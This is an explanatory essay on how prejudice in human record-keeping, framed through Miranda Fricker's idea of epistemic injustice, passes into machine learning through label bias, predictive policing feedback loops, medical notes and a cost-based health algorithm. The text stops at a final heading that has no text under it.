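# How prejudice and distortion in human knowledge practices enter machine learning systems

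## Epistemic injustice and how a model learns

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. People and institutions make most of those examples. Police officers write reports, doctors record diagnoses, managers grade their staff, and many people post text online. Developers collect this material and train models on it. If the people who made a record disbelieved some speakers without good reason, or had no word for what some of them had gone through, a model can learn the resulting record as if it were fact.

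Philosophers call the human side of this problem epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower. The British philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term and described two forms. In testimonial injustice, a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about who the speaker is. In hermeneutical injustice, people are at a disadvantage in understanding or conveying their own experience, because others formed the shared concepts without them.

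### The witness whom the police did not believe

On the evening of 22 April 1993, a small gang of white teenagers stabbed Stephen Lawrence, a Black eighteen-year-old, at a bus stop in south-east London. His friend Duwayne Brooks, also Black, was waiting with him and was unhurt. When the police arrived, Lawrence lay bleeding on the pavement and Brooks was the main source of information about the crime. A public inquiry under Sir William Macpherson later found that the officers made very little use of him. They apparently assumed there had been a fight. Nobody suggested taking Brooks along to search the area, although he knew where the attackers had last been, and the only senior officer present before the ambulance came did not try to find out from him what had happened.

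Fricker's *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* (2012) treats this as a clear case of testimonial injustice. The officers mostly did not ask Brooks what he knew, which Fricker calls pre-emptive silencing, and when he did speak they mistook his distress for aggression. Fricker argues that this was a primary cause of the failed investigation, because the police lost their chance to gather evidence at the scene. This is her interpretation of the inquiry's findings, and it is hard to say how much would have changed if the police had listened to Brooks properly. The essay also supposed that a successful prosecution would probably never be possible, but a court convicted two of the killers almost 20 years after the murder, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Stephen Lawrence Inquiry is published*.

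The general account behind this reading comes from *Testimonial Injustice*, a chapter of Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). A hearer ought to match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. Giving less is a credibility deficit, and giving more is a credibility excess. Prejudice usually has a small effect. A speaker's accent, for instance, will seldom make anyone reject an obviously believable statement, but it can lower the speaker's credibility slightly, sometimes enough that the hearer does not accept a true statement they would otherwise have accepted.

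Fricker counts a credibility deficit as an injustice only when it results from prejudice. Suppose an ethicist looks up a new acquaintance online, finds him listed under medical sciences, and discounts his opinion on a question of moral philosophy. He is in fact an ethicist too, employed in a medical department. Her mistake was innocent, and Fricker would not call it an injustice even if it had come from a careless search. Fricker concedes that this is largely a matter of terminology.

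Prejudices also differ in how much of a person's life they affect. Referees at a science journal may have a dogmatic dislike of one research method, which can seriously harm the researchers who use it but doesn't affect the rest of their lives. Racial prejudice affects a person at work, at school, in politics and in the courts, and Fricker calls the resulting injustice systematic. Brooks's case was of this kind. Stephen Lawrence's mother, Doreen, told the inquiry that the police had seen the family as "gullible simpletons", and that one senior detective had said someone must have primed her to ask questions.

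*Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice* (Fricker, 2017) requires the misjudgement to be sincere. Someone who knows that a witness is truthful and sets out to discredit him commits a different wrong. This matters for data because an officer who records that a witness was unreliable may honestly believe it, and nothing in the entry will show whether the judgement was sound.

Philosophers disagree about whether credibility excess can also be an injustice. Fricker thinks it generally is not, because believing a speaker too much does not insult them as a knower, and because giving one person more credibility does not leave less for others. She makes an exception for someone who has become arrogant and closed-minded through a lifetime of undeserved deference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* describes two critics, José Medina and Emmalon Davis, who want a broader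 concept. Davis points to flattering stereotypes, such as the idea that all Asians are good at mathematics, which lead others to take people seriously only on the subjects that the stereotype assigns to them.

Fricker's main fictional example seems to support the critics. In *To Kill a Mockingbird*, an all-white jury in 1930s Alabama convicts Tom Robinson, a Black man, of raping a white woman, despite strong evidence of his innocence. Fricker describes the trial as a zero-sum contest between his word and his accuser's. In such a contest, believing the accuser too much does the same damage as believing the accused too little. The same is true whenever a decision-maker has to choose between two conflicting sources.

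### An experience without a name

Women were sexually harassed long before the phrase "sexual harassment" entered English in the 1970s, and Fricker uses their situation to explain hermeneutical injustice. Without the concept, a woman whose superior kept touching or propositioning her at work could feel that something was wrong but be unable to say what, either to herself or to an employer. Women in the consciousness-raising movement developed the concept together by comparing their experiences. They could then explain the conduct to others and had more power to stop it.

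Nobody had a term for sexual harassment, but the lack of one harmed the people being harassed and not their harassers. Fricker attributes this gap to "hermeneutical marginalisation", in this case women's smaller role in the professions that supply a society with its concepts, such as law, journalism and scholarship. Nobody in a conversation has to be at fault for the failure to understand. A hearer may try sincerely and still fail because speaker and hearer share too few concepts. Fricker thinks that patient listening helps somewhat, but that new gaps will keep opening as long as the underlying inequality of power remains.

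The same person can also suffer both forms of injustice. Before medicine recognised postnatal depression, a woman with it had trouble describing it, and a doctor with a low opinion of women's testimony would then discount what she did manage to say.

The original account pays too little attention to people who understand their own experience well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises work by the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Trystan Goetze, who argue that a marginalised group may develop good concepts of its own and still suffer because more powerful people do not share them. This seems right. When such concepts exist, whoever draws up a form or a list of categories could learn of them by asking.

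### One officer's prejudice and a force's routine

The Macpherson inquiry's best-known conclusion was that London's Metropolitan Police was institutionally racist. Its definition, which the Home Secretary read to the House of Commons, was "the collective failure of an organisation" to provide a proper service to people because of their colour, culture or ethnic origin (Hansard, 1999). The head of the force had feared that the public would take "institutionally racist" to mean that most officers were racists. Fricker argues that an institution can have the vice of racism even when its members, as private individuals, do not.

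One way is through procedures, such as a minimum height for a job, which shuts out more applicants from ethnic groups whose average height is lower, whatever the recruiters think of them. Another is through workplace culture. A police officer with no racist views at home may go along with the jokes and stereotypes at work, because refusing would mean no longer being one of the group. The Black Police Association told the inquiry that Black officers largely conformed to this culture too.

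Anderson adds an imaginary case in which nobody needs to be prejudiced. No one gets round to updating a court's list of expert witnesses, so the same older white men keep testifying, and the people a newer list would have included never get to speak. Fricker accepts this as a structural form of testimonial injustice. Of all these cases, Anderson's is the most like a dataset, because an old record still determines whose knowledge counts after everyone has stopped thinking about it.

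Fricker gave the subject its name, but others had worked on it earlier. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, traces the concept to twentieth-century Black feminist theory. Vivian May finds that Anna Julia Cooper anticipated it in the 1890s, when she wrote that Black women were not fully recognized as knowers. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, point to the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, whose theory of knowledge gives weight to the wisdom that Black women gain from experience and pass on through their communities. They also repeat a criticism they credit to Berenstain (2020), that Fricker did not fully acknowledge this work.

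Besides the missing citations, critics say Fricker overlooked how race and gender combine and failed to treat women of colour as people who create knowledge. *The methodological is political*, an article in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, also objects to the book's method because it omits the argument, made earlier by Black, postcolonial and Marxist feminists, that ethically committed perspectives can carry authority as knowledge. Kay and colleagues acknowledge these limitations but keep Fricker's framework, as does Mollema, because so much later work builds on it.

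### How a model learns from labels

Supervised learning, in which developers give a model past cases together with the answers, is the simplest setting for seeing what a model does with such records. In an invented example, a complaints office wants a program to estimate how likely a complaint is to be true. Its archive holds twenty complaints, ten from the North district and ten from the South, all with a supporting document attached. The features, which are the facts the model receives about each case, are the district and whether a document is attached. For each complaint, an officer recorded a verdict, 1 for believable and 0 for not believable. This verdict is the label, the answer that training teaches the model to reproduce. The officers believed eight of the northern complaints and five of the southern ones.

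Training also needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is squared error, the square of the difference between prediction and label. Since the southern complaints all have the same features, the model must give them all the same prediction, *p*, and its total loss on them is

5(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*²

This is 5 if *p* is 0 or 1, and is lowest, at 2.5, when *p* = 0.5. For the northern complaints the loss is 8(1 − *p*)² + 2*p*², which is lowest at *p* = 0.8. In both districts the best prediction is the average of the labels.

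The result is general. Write *X* for the features, *Y* for the label and *f*(*x*) for the model's prediction when the features have the value *x*. Then the expected loss splits into two parts:

E[(*Y* − *f*(*x*))² | *X* = *x*] = Var(*Y* | *X* = *x*) + (E[*Y* | *X* = *x*] − *f*(*x*))²

Here E is an average and Var is the scatter of the labels around their average. The model cannot change the scatter. The other part is zero exactly when *f*(*x*) equals E[*Y* | *X* = *x*], the average label given the features. Training therefore moves the predictions towards that average, given enough examples and a flexible enough model. Log loss, which developers use more often for yes-or-no labels, is also lowest when the prediction equals that average.

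Now suppose that eight complaints in ten were true in both districts. Let *T* be 1 for a true complaint and 0 for a false one. Then

E[*Y* | *X* = *x*] = E[*T* | *X* = *x*] + E[*Y* − *T* | *X* = *x*]

The last term is the officers' average error, which is zero for the North and −0.3 for the South. The southern errors lean one way and differ from the northern ones, so they amount to label bias. If the officers had erred equally often in both directions, their mistakes would have been noise, which averages out over many cases. Here, collecting more complaints of the same kind would only fix the southern prediction more firmly at 0.5.

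Fricker's distinction between prejudice and innocent error makes no difference to this arithmetic. The model arrives at 0.5 whether the officers distrusted southerners or a faulty scanner cut off the last page of every southern statement.

An ordinary test won't reveal the problem either. Developers test a model on examples kept out of training, and they treat the labels of those examples as correct and call them the ground truth. But in the complaints office, the same officers labeled both the training examples and the test examples. The table compares two possible predictions for southern complaints, on a test set with the same proportions as the archive.

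| Prediction for southern complaints | Average squared error against the officers' labels | Average squared error against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, the rate at which officers believed them | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8, the rate at which they were true | 0.34 | 0.16 |

If the office judged the models by its own records, it would reject the better one. The accuracy it reports measures how often a model agrees with its officers. To learn that the officers were wrong, the office would need outside evidence, such as a new investigation of complaints they had dismissed.

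A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns in much the same way from very large collections of text. It assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and training raises the probability of the one the writer used, so the label is in effect whatever people happened to write. Developers then usually train the model further on example answers and on people's ratings of its replies.

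### The claim that algorithms escape human bias

A common view is that handing decisions to a program removes human prejudice from them, because the program applies the same formula to every case and has no loyalties or dislikes. Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* connects this view with what the philosopher Louise Antony calls "Dragnet objectivity", after a 1950s television detective who wanted only the facts. Johnson cites a survey published by the Pew Research Center in 2018, in which 40% of respondents thought that algorithmic decisions could be free of the biases found in human ones, while 58% thought that computer programs would always reflect human bias.

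## What institutions record and whom they watch

A program that works only from the facts has to take them from somebody's records, and no institution records everything that happens. A burglary enters a police database only if someone reports it or an officer comes across it, and if an officer then writes it down as a burglary. The chance that an event appears in the data is therefore a product:

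P(event appears in the data) = P(event happens) × P(someone observes and records it, given that it happens)

Call the first factor *λ* and the second *q*. For two districts of the same size,

(entries from District 1) / (entries from District 2) = (*λ*₁ / *λ*₂) × (*q*₁ / *q*₂)

If people in both districts behave identically, *λ*₁ / *λ*₂ is 1, and the ratio of recorded offences equals the ratio of observation rates. Suppose each district has 1,000 drug offences a year, and the police learn of 30% of them in District 1 and 10% in District 2. The database will hold 300 offences from District 1 and 100 from District 2. A model trained on it will predict three times as much crime in District 1, and more years of data won't change that.

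A crime can be missing from police data because nobody reported it or because the police did not record the report. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) distinguishes these two causes. Victims or witnesses make about 80% of reports, and police on the scene make about 6%. In Kensington, one of the paper's examples, the police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes at all. Local forces can almost never supply the information needed to tell which of the two happened.

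### Drug records in Oakland

To find out how far police data differ from actual behaviour, researchers need a measure of behaviour that does not come from the police. Health surveys provide one for drug use, and Kristian Lum and William Isaac used such a survey in *To predict and serve?* (2016), a study of Oakland, California. They built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics and used a 2011 national survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square of the city. By this estimate, drug users lived all over Oakland, roughly in proportion to population. But police had made most of their drug arrests around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where residents were largely non-white and poor. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

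Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, at the time one of the largest American sellers of predictive policing software. The algorithm adapts a model of earthquakes and their aftershocks. In simplified form, the predicted crime rate in a place at time *t* is

rate(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *θω*e^(−*ω*(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

Here *μ* is the place's background rate, and the sum runs over past recorded incidents, at times *t*ᵢ. Each incident temporarily raises the predicted rate. The number *θ* sets how many further incidents each one adds to the prediction, and *ω* sets how quickly the effect fades. Every quantity in the formula comes from recorded incidents, so the formula predicts what the police will record next.

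For each day of 2011, Lum and Isaac noted which squares the algorithm would flag for extra patrols. Black residents would have faced these patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at one and a half times the white rate. Estimated drug use was similar in all the groups. In an American Mathematical Society article on the study, the estimate is slightly higher for white people, at just over 15%. Place acted as a proxy for race in a city as divided as Oakland, although PredPol's founders had called the system race-neutral because it used only the type, place and time of past crimes.

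Critics objected that the estimate placed drug use in people's homes, when people also take drugs elsewhere. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and that research suggests most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. This seems a fair defence of the city-wide comparison, but a weaker one for a street market that draws buyers from elsewhere. Another objection was that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum replied that drugs were the offence for which an independent measure existed, and that any reasonable model would have made similar predictions from the same records.

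According to The Markup (2021), a study by PredPol's founders in Los Angeles found that people of colour were arrested at about the same overall rate whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. But analysts often work from the same records as the software, so similar rates are weak evidence that either is fair.

### Records made under unlawful policing

Oakland's records could have become skewed without anyone breaking a rule, but *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examined places where officers had broken the law while producing the data. It identified thirteen American jurisdictions that used or developed predictive systems during periods for which courts or government investigators had documented corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine of them, data from those periods were available to the systems. The evidence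 on the other four was inconclusive. Secrecy about the software usually kept the researchers from establishing whether the systems had used the available data. Of the three jurisdictions they studied in detail, only Chicago offered strong evidence that its system had used the tainted records.

Their examples also show that misconduct can make police records understate some offences and overstate others. In New York, more than a hundred retired senior officers told researchers that pressure to show falling crime had led some commanders to manipulate the statistics. Some commanders went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints. Officers also planted drugs on innocent people or falsified records to meet arrest quotas. The same department could therefore have too few serious crimes on file and too many minor arrests. In Los Angeles, the police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults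 as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. The error came to light only in 2015, after the force had begun working with PredPol, though there is no confirmation that these entries reached the software.

Chicago's program scored people instead of places. Lum and Isaac report that in late 2013 a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent criminal record, and warned him not to commit any further crimes. He was one of about 400 people on the department's "heat list". The department called it the Strategic Subject List, and by 2017 the published data covered 398,684 people. Most of the variables used to calculate the scores came from arrests, which do not always lead to a conviction. Richardson and colleagues cite analyses showing that over a third of the people listed had never been arrested or been a victim of a crime, and that almost 70% of that group had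 a high score. More than half of the city's Black men under thirty had a score.

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated an early version of the list and found that it did not reduce gun violence. But in the following year, people on the list were 50% more likely than similar people to have at least one contact card, the form that Chicago officers fill in after a street stop. In the terms used above, being on the list raised a person's *q*. The published variables did not include contact cards, so this was not a complete feedback loop, but it is evidence from a real police force that a prediction can change what police record about someone.

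### Patrols that follow their own records

A complete feedback loop forms when police patrol where a model directs them and the crime they find there becomes the model's new training data. Lum and Isaac simulated such a loop, assuming that extra patrols would discover 20% more crime wherever they went. As they added these incidents to the records each day, the algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the areas it was already targeting.

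Suppose Districts 1 and 2 each have 100 offences a month, and the police have ten patrol cars. Each car discovers five offences a month in either district. The police file starts with 60 old offences from District 1 and 40 from District 2. Under proportional patrols, the police divide the cars between the districts in the same ratio as the offences on file. Under winner-takes-all patrols, they send every car to the district with more offences on file.

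| Month | Proportional: entries from Districts 1 and 2 | District 1's share | Winner-takes-all: entries from Districts 1 and 2 | District 1's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 and 40 | 60% | 60 and 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 90 and 60 | 60% | 110 and 40 | 73% |
| 2 | 120 and 80 | 60% | 160 and 40 | 80% |
| 12 | 420 and 280 | 60% | 660 and 40 | 94% |

The true share is 50% throughout. Winner-takes-all patrols move the recorded share further from 50% every month. Proportional patrols preserve the original error exactly, though they look more reasonable, and after a year the recorded share is based on seven times as much data.

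The table leaves out chance. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) includes it by modelling proportional patrols as an urn of coloured balls. The urn holds a red ball for each entry from District 1 and a black ball for each entry from District 2. Every day an officer draws a ball, returns it, and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour.

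When the two districts have equal crime rates, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, it is equally likely to settle at any split. The officer never learns that the districts are alike, because chance results early on determine where most of the later evidence comes from.

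Now let the officer find a crime on 10% of visits to District 1 and 11% of visits to District 2. The officer ought to spend about 52% of days in District 2. But if the urn holds *n*₁ red and *n*₂ black balls, the chance that the next ball added is black is

*n*₂*λ*₂ / (*n*₁*λ*₁ + *n*₂*λ*₂)

and not *λ*₂ / (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂), which would give the right proportion. Each black ball makes further black balls more likely. Ensign and colleagues prove that District 2's share eventually approaches 100%.

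The drift can be very slow. With a one-point difference, the average course of this urn requires the count for District 1 to grow about a thousandfold before the ratio between the districts doubles, so no police force would notice. Larger differences and software that discards old incidents both speed up the drift. Ensign and colleagues simulated both features using estimates for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. The busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share converged to 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

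Their correction discards some of what the patrols find. Before adding a ball, the officer draws a second one from the urn and adds the new ball only if the two draws differ in colour. A force that sends 60% of its patrols to District 1 would then keep 40% of the incidents it discovers there and 60% of those it discovers in District 2. In the first month of the table, proportional patrols found 30 offences in District 1 and 20 in District 2. Keeping 40% of the 30 and 60% of the 20 leaves 12 in each district, which matches the equal crime rates. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled.

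Ensign and colleagues simulated a year of PredPol 300 times with the same filter applied to its inputs and 300 times without it. Without the filter, the division of patrols varied widely between runs. With it, the division was still noisy but stayed around the correct ratio. The method needs at least some patrols in every district, because weighting can't recover crimes from a district that no officers visit. It also assumes that officers who visit a district find crime there in proportion to how much there is. If they stop and search people more readily in District 1, the filter doesn't correct for that, because it adjusts only for how often they go there.

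### What victims report

Companies that sell these systems have replied that the critics modelled the wrong data (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021, *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*). PredPol said it did not use data on arrests or drug offences. Azavea, which created the rival system HunchLab, said it focused on property and violent crime and relied on victims' reports.

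As a reply to the feedback loop, this has considerable force. A victim can call the police whether or not a patrol car is nearby. Ensign and colleagues also analysed an urn to which both districts contribute reports every day, wherever the officer goes. If reports are accurate and count for as much as discoveries, District 1's share of patrols settles at

*x* = (1 + *κ*)/2 − √[((1 + *κ*)/2)² − *κs*]

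where *s* is its true share of crime, *κ* = (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂) / (*λ*₂ − *λ*₁), and District 2 has the higher crime rate. With rates of 10% and 11%, *x* is 46.4% and the correct figure is 47.6%, so the runaway has all but disappeared. With rates of 10% and 20%, District 1 gets 26.8% of patrols when it should get 33.3%. That is a real error but a much smaller one than sending no patrols at all.

Patrols may also discover less crime than the simulations assume. Akpinar and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Pittsburgh in which 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to four arrests. Serious violent crime fell by 34% in the temporary hot spots and by 24% in the chronic ones. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a reduction in crime.

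Reports in the urn model are accurate by assumption, but real reports leave out many crimes. In the United States in 2018, victims reported 63% of robberies and 61% of aggravated assaults to the police, but only 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. Some victims who did not report feared reprisals, knew the offender, or thought the police would consider the crime trivial.

In one American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44% of assaults in which both people were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. This evidence does not support the idea that reporting is lowest in Black neighbourhoods. Findings on poverty are mixed. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites one study in which people in poorer neighbourhoods were less inclined to report crime, and a later analysis that found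 the effect only among men. It also cites evidence that people report more when they see the police as just and legitimate. Few cities have the local figures they would need to tell which way their own data are skewed.

Bogotá's chamber of commerce regularly surveys about 10,000 people across the city's 19 urban districts, asking whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime to match these figures and trained a model like PredPol's on only the reported crimes. The predicted hot spots shifted from districts with high crime and low reporting towards districts where people reported more. Differences in victim reporting were enough to cause this shift, without any data from crimes that patrols discovered. The harm includes too little policing as well as too much, since people who have given up on the police become less likely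 to see an officer when they need one.

Some police forces still plan patrols from this kind of data. *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025, preliminary draft) describes how station commanders in Colombia's National Police receive regular briefings that combine all types of crime into a single count of reports. Victims report 29% of crimes nationally, but 45% in Bogotá and 16% in rural areas.

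The researchers tested whether experienced officers adjust for differences in reporting rates themselves. They showed 182 police captains the number of reports from two invented neighbourhoods, let them look up the share of crimes that victims report in each, and paid them to pick the one with more crime. For example, 120 reports at a 75% reporting rate imply 160 crimes, while 100 reports at 50% imply 200, so the neighbourhood with fewer reports has more crime. The captains chose correctly 77% of the time when the raw counts pointed to the right answer, and 41% of the time when they did not. More than a third chose not to look at the reporting rates, although doing so was free. An algorithm that made the correction did not improve the average result, because the officers who most needed its advice overrode it. Because the neighbourhoods were fictitious, prejudice against residents is unlikely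 to explain the mistakes.

Sources differ on whether police in Baltimore have used predictive tools. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) write in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that they have done so since around 2018, but Richardson and colleagues had earlier found only an expression of interest and no evidence of a finalised contract. Semsar and colleagues used the city's crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols, comparing PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot-spot maps, which show where crime has been densest. Both produced feedback loops. PredPol's algorithm was the most accurate in seven of the eight scenarios, and in five it divided police most evenly between Black and white neighbourhoods. However, they conclude that it also amplified bias faster. In some scenarios the feedback loop sent more police to white neighbourhoods.

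The Baltimore results are a good reason not to assume that every city is like Oakland, but they depend on giving every crime the same 40% chance of being reported, wherever it happened. The simulation also took police records as the true pattern of crime, so it could not detect any distortion already in them. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes an audit that does not require knowing the true pattern. It compares each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas and flags outliers. According to the paper, this does not estimate the missing crime, but it could show a city where a victim survey would be most useful.

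### Missed diagnoses and doubted patients

Medical records depend on observation in the same way. A disease enters a patient's record only if the patient reaches a clinician who takes the symptoms seriously, orders the right test and writes down the result. If any of these steps fails, most datasets count the patient as healthy.

Suppose that in each of two groups, 200 of every 1,000 people have a disease. Doctors diagnose 90% of the cases in the first group and 60% in the second, so the records show 180 cases per 1,000 people in the first and 120 in the second. A model trained on these records will estimate the risk at 18% for the first group and 12% for the second, and its training data will label the 80 undiagnosed patients in the second group as healthy. This is label bias, as with the officers in the complaints office, but here the labels may be wrong because nobody checked for the disease.

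Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, name substandard care and barriers to access as causes of underdiagnosis. To measure how missed diagnoses affect a model, they took seven datasets, including chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions, and changed a chosen fraction of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, in the training data only. In other runs they instead removed members of that group from the training data. Removing people did less damage than researchers usually suppose. Label bias mattered more, especially when a model could infer group membership from proxies.

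If that holds generally, a hospital may gain little from adding records from a neglected group if those records contain the same missed diagnoses. The experiment measures only the errors that the researchers introduced. In the original skin dataset, 28% of the images of light skin and 19% of those of dark skin have a positive label, and no one can tell from the labels how much of that difference is due to underdiagnosis.

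Doctors can also express doubt about a patient in their notes. Beach and colleagues (2021), in *Testimonial Injustice: Linguistic Bias in the Medical Records of Black Patients and Women*, searched physicians' notes for three signs of disbelief: quotation marks around a patient's words, verbs such as "claims" or "insists", and phrasing that presents a symptom as the patient's report rather than as fact. All three were more common in notes about Black patients than about white patients. Notes about women contained more quotations than notes about men but did not differ on the other two measures. Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, found that at an American medical centre, the odds of having a negative description, such as "noncompliant", in their notes were about two and a half times as high for Black patients as for white patients.

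A single phrase in a medical note doesn't prove that the doctor disbelieved the patient, and a quotation may be the most accurate way to record what the patient said. A consistent difference between groups in the use of such phrases is harder to explain away. The wording can also affect later care, because a doctor who reads that a patient "claims" to be in severe pain may start out sceptical. A language model trained on such notes can learn this wording as well as the medical content.

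### Knowledge that nobody collects

Weighting and filtering can only adjust what has been recorded. In *Discredited Data* (2022), the legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe argues that much of the relevant knowledge never is recorded. The article is about pretrial algorithms, which American courts use in deciding whether to release people before trial. Okidegbe thinks these tools discriminate partly because their data are biased, which is the usual explanation, and partly because their developers draw exclusively on what the article calls carceral knowledge sources (the police, the courts and pretrial services agencies). Some of these tools, for instance, predict rearrest, which depends on being caught as well as on offending.

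Developers have traditionally discredited and left out the knowledge of the communities that these institutions affect most, and Okidegbe wants them to use it. For example, a court file might show that a defendant missed a hearing, while neighbours could explain that the only bus to the courthouse had stopped running. A developer who had only the file would treat the missed hearing as a fact about the defendant. Saifee (2026) similarly argues that the "data-driven" approach to criminal law reform excludes data "from below" that could suggest new ways to reduce both incarceration and crime.

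This is close to what Fricker calls pre-emptive silencing, since nobody asks the people concerned. Unlike in the Brooks case, no particular officer has to misjudge a particular witness, because whoever chooses the databases determines in advance whether these people are heard.

The community data Okidegbe proposes would also come from some residents more than others, and the people with the worst experience of officials may be the least willing to answer more questions. But a neighbourhood survey would still be useful if its gaps differed from those in the police database, because comparing the two could expose omissions that neither would reveal alone.

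## Choosing what the model predicts

A model can mislead even when its records are complete and correct. A health insurer, for example, has exact records of what it paid for each patient's care. If a hospital tries to find its sickest patients by using a model to predict their bills, the predictions can be accurate and still identify the wrong patients.

Developers have to choose a model's target variable, the quantity it predicts. They usually start with a vague aim, such as finding the patients who need more help or the defendants who would be dangerous if released. Supervised learning needs a recorded answer for every past case, so they look for a variable in the database that approximates this aim. Data scientists call this step problem formulation. It favours what institutions already record for their own purposes, such as payments and arrests.

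### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many large American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose who gets them. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools, using data from a large academic hospital. Outside researchers rarely see how such products work, but this team had the tool's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health records.

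The main sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all of them insured. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

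To check for bias, the researchers asked whether Black and white patients with the same score had the same outcomes on average. If *R* is the score and *Y* the outcome, an unbiased score satisfies

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, white]

Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar healthcare costs, averaging $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score. But the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

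Both results are possible because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 a year. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition leads to $2,000 of spending for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five would then both have a predicted cost of $8,000. If the programme admits everyone at or above that cost, a white patient with four conditions gets in and a Black patient with four does not. Even a perfect prediction of cost would give the same result.

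Average spending gave no hint of the problem. Black patients cost more overall, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they had more illnesses.

Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for the lower spending. Even insured patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work, and many Black patients have good historical reasons to distrust the health system. Doctors also perceive Black patients differently, including in how well they tolerate pain. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. Some of the spending gap may therefore come from doctors who discounted what patients told them. But spending is also low for a patient who could not get time off for an appointment, and the algorithm treats low spending as a sign of good health in both cases.

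The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase is an estimate of the size of the disparity, and no retrained model came close to 46.5%. The swaps relied on the conditions that patients turned out to have, and that information isn't available to a model that scores patients in advance.

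To see what a different target could achieve, the team trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, again without race. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table shows who was in each model's highest-risk group, at or above the 97th percentile.

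| Target | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of these targets would be defensible, and each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. Yet the Black share of the highest-risk group nearly doubled between the first and the last. The group's share of total costs fell by about a quarter, which is a drawback for a hospital that mainly wants to find expensive patients. This objection is weaker than it looks, because these programmes work mostly by preventing medical crises and increase some other kinds of spending, such as primary care.

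Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within the same score bands would have raised it to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and found the same bias. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested having the model predict an index that combined cost and health, instead of cost alone, while keeping the same features and training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

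Chronic conditions are an imperfect target too, because missed diagnoses make a group look healthier than it is. Blood tests avoid some of this problem, but only for patients whose doctors ordered them.

### Training on what patients say about their pain

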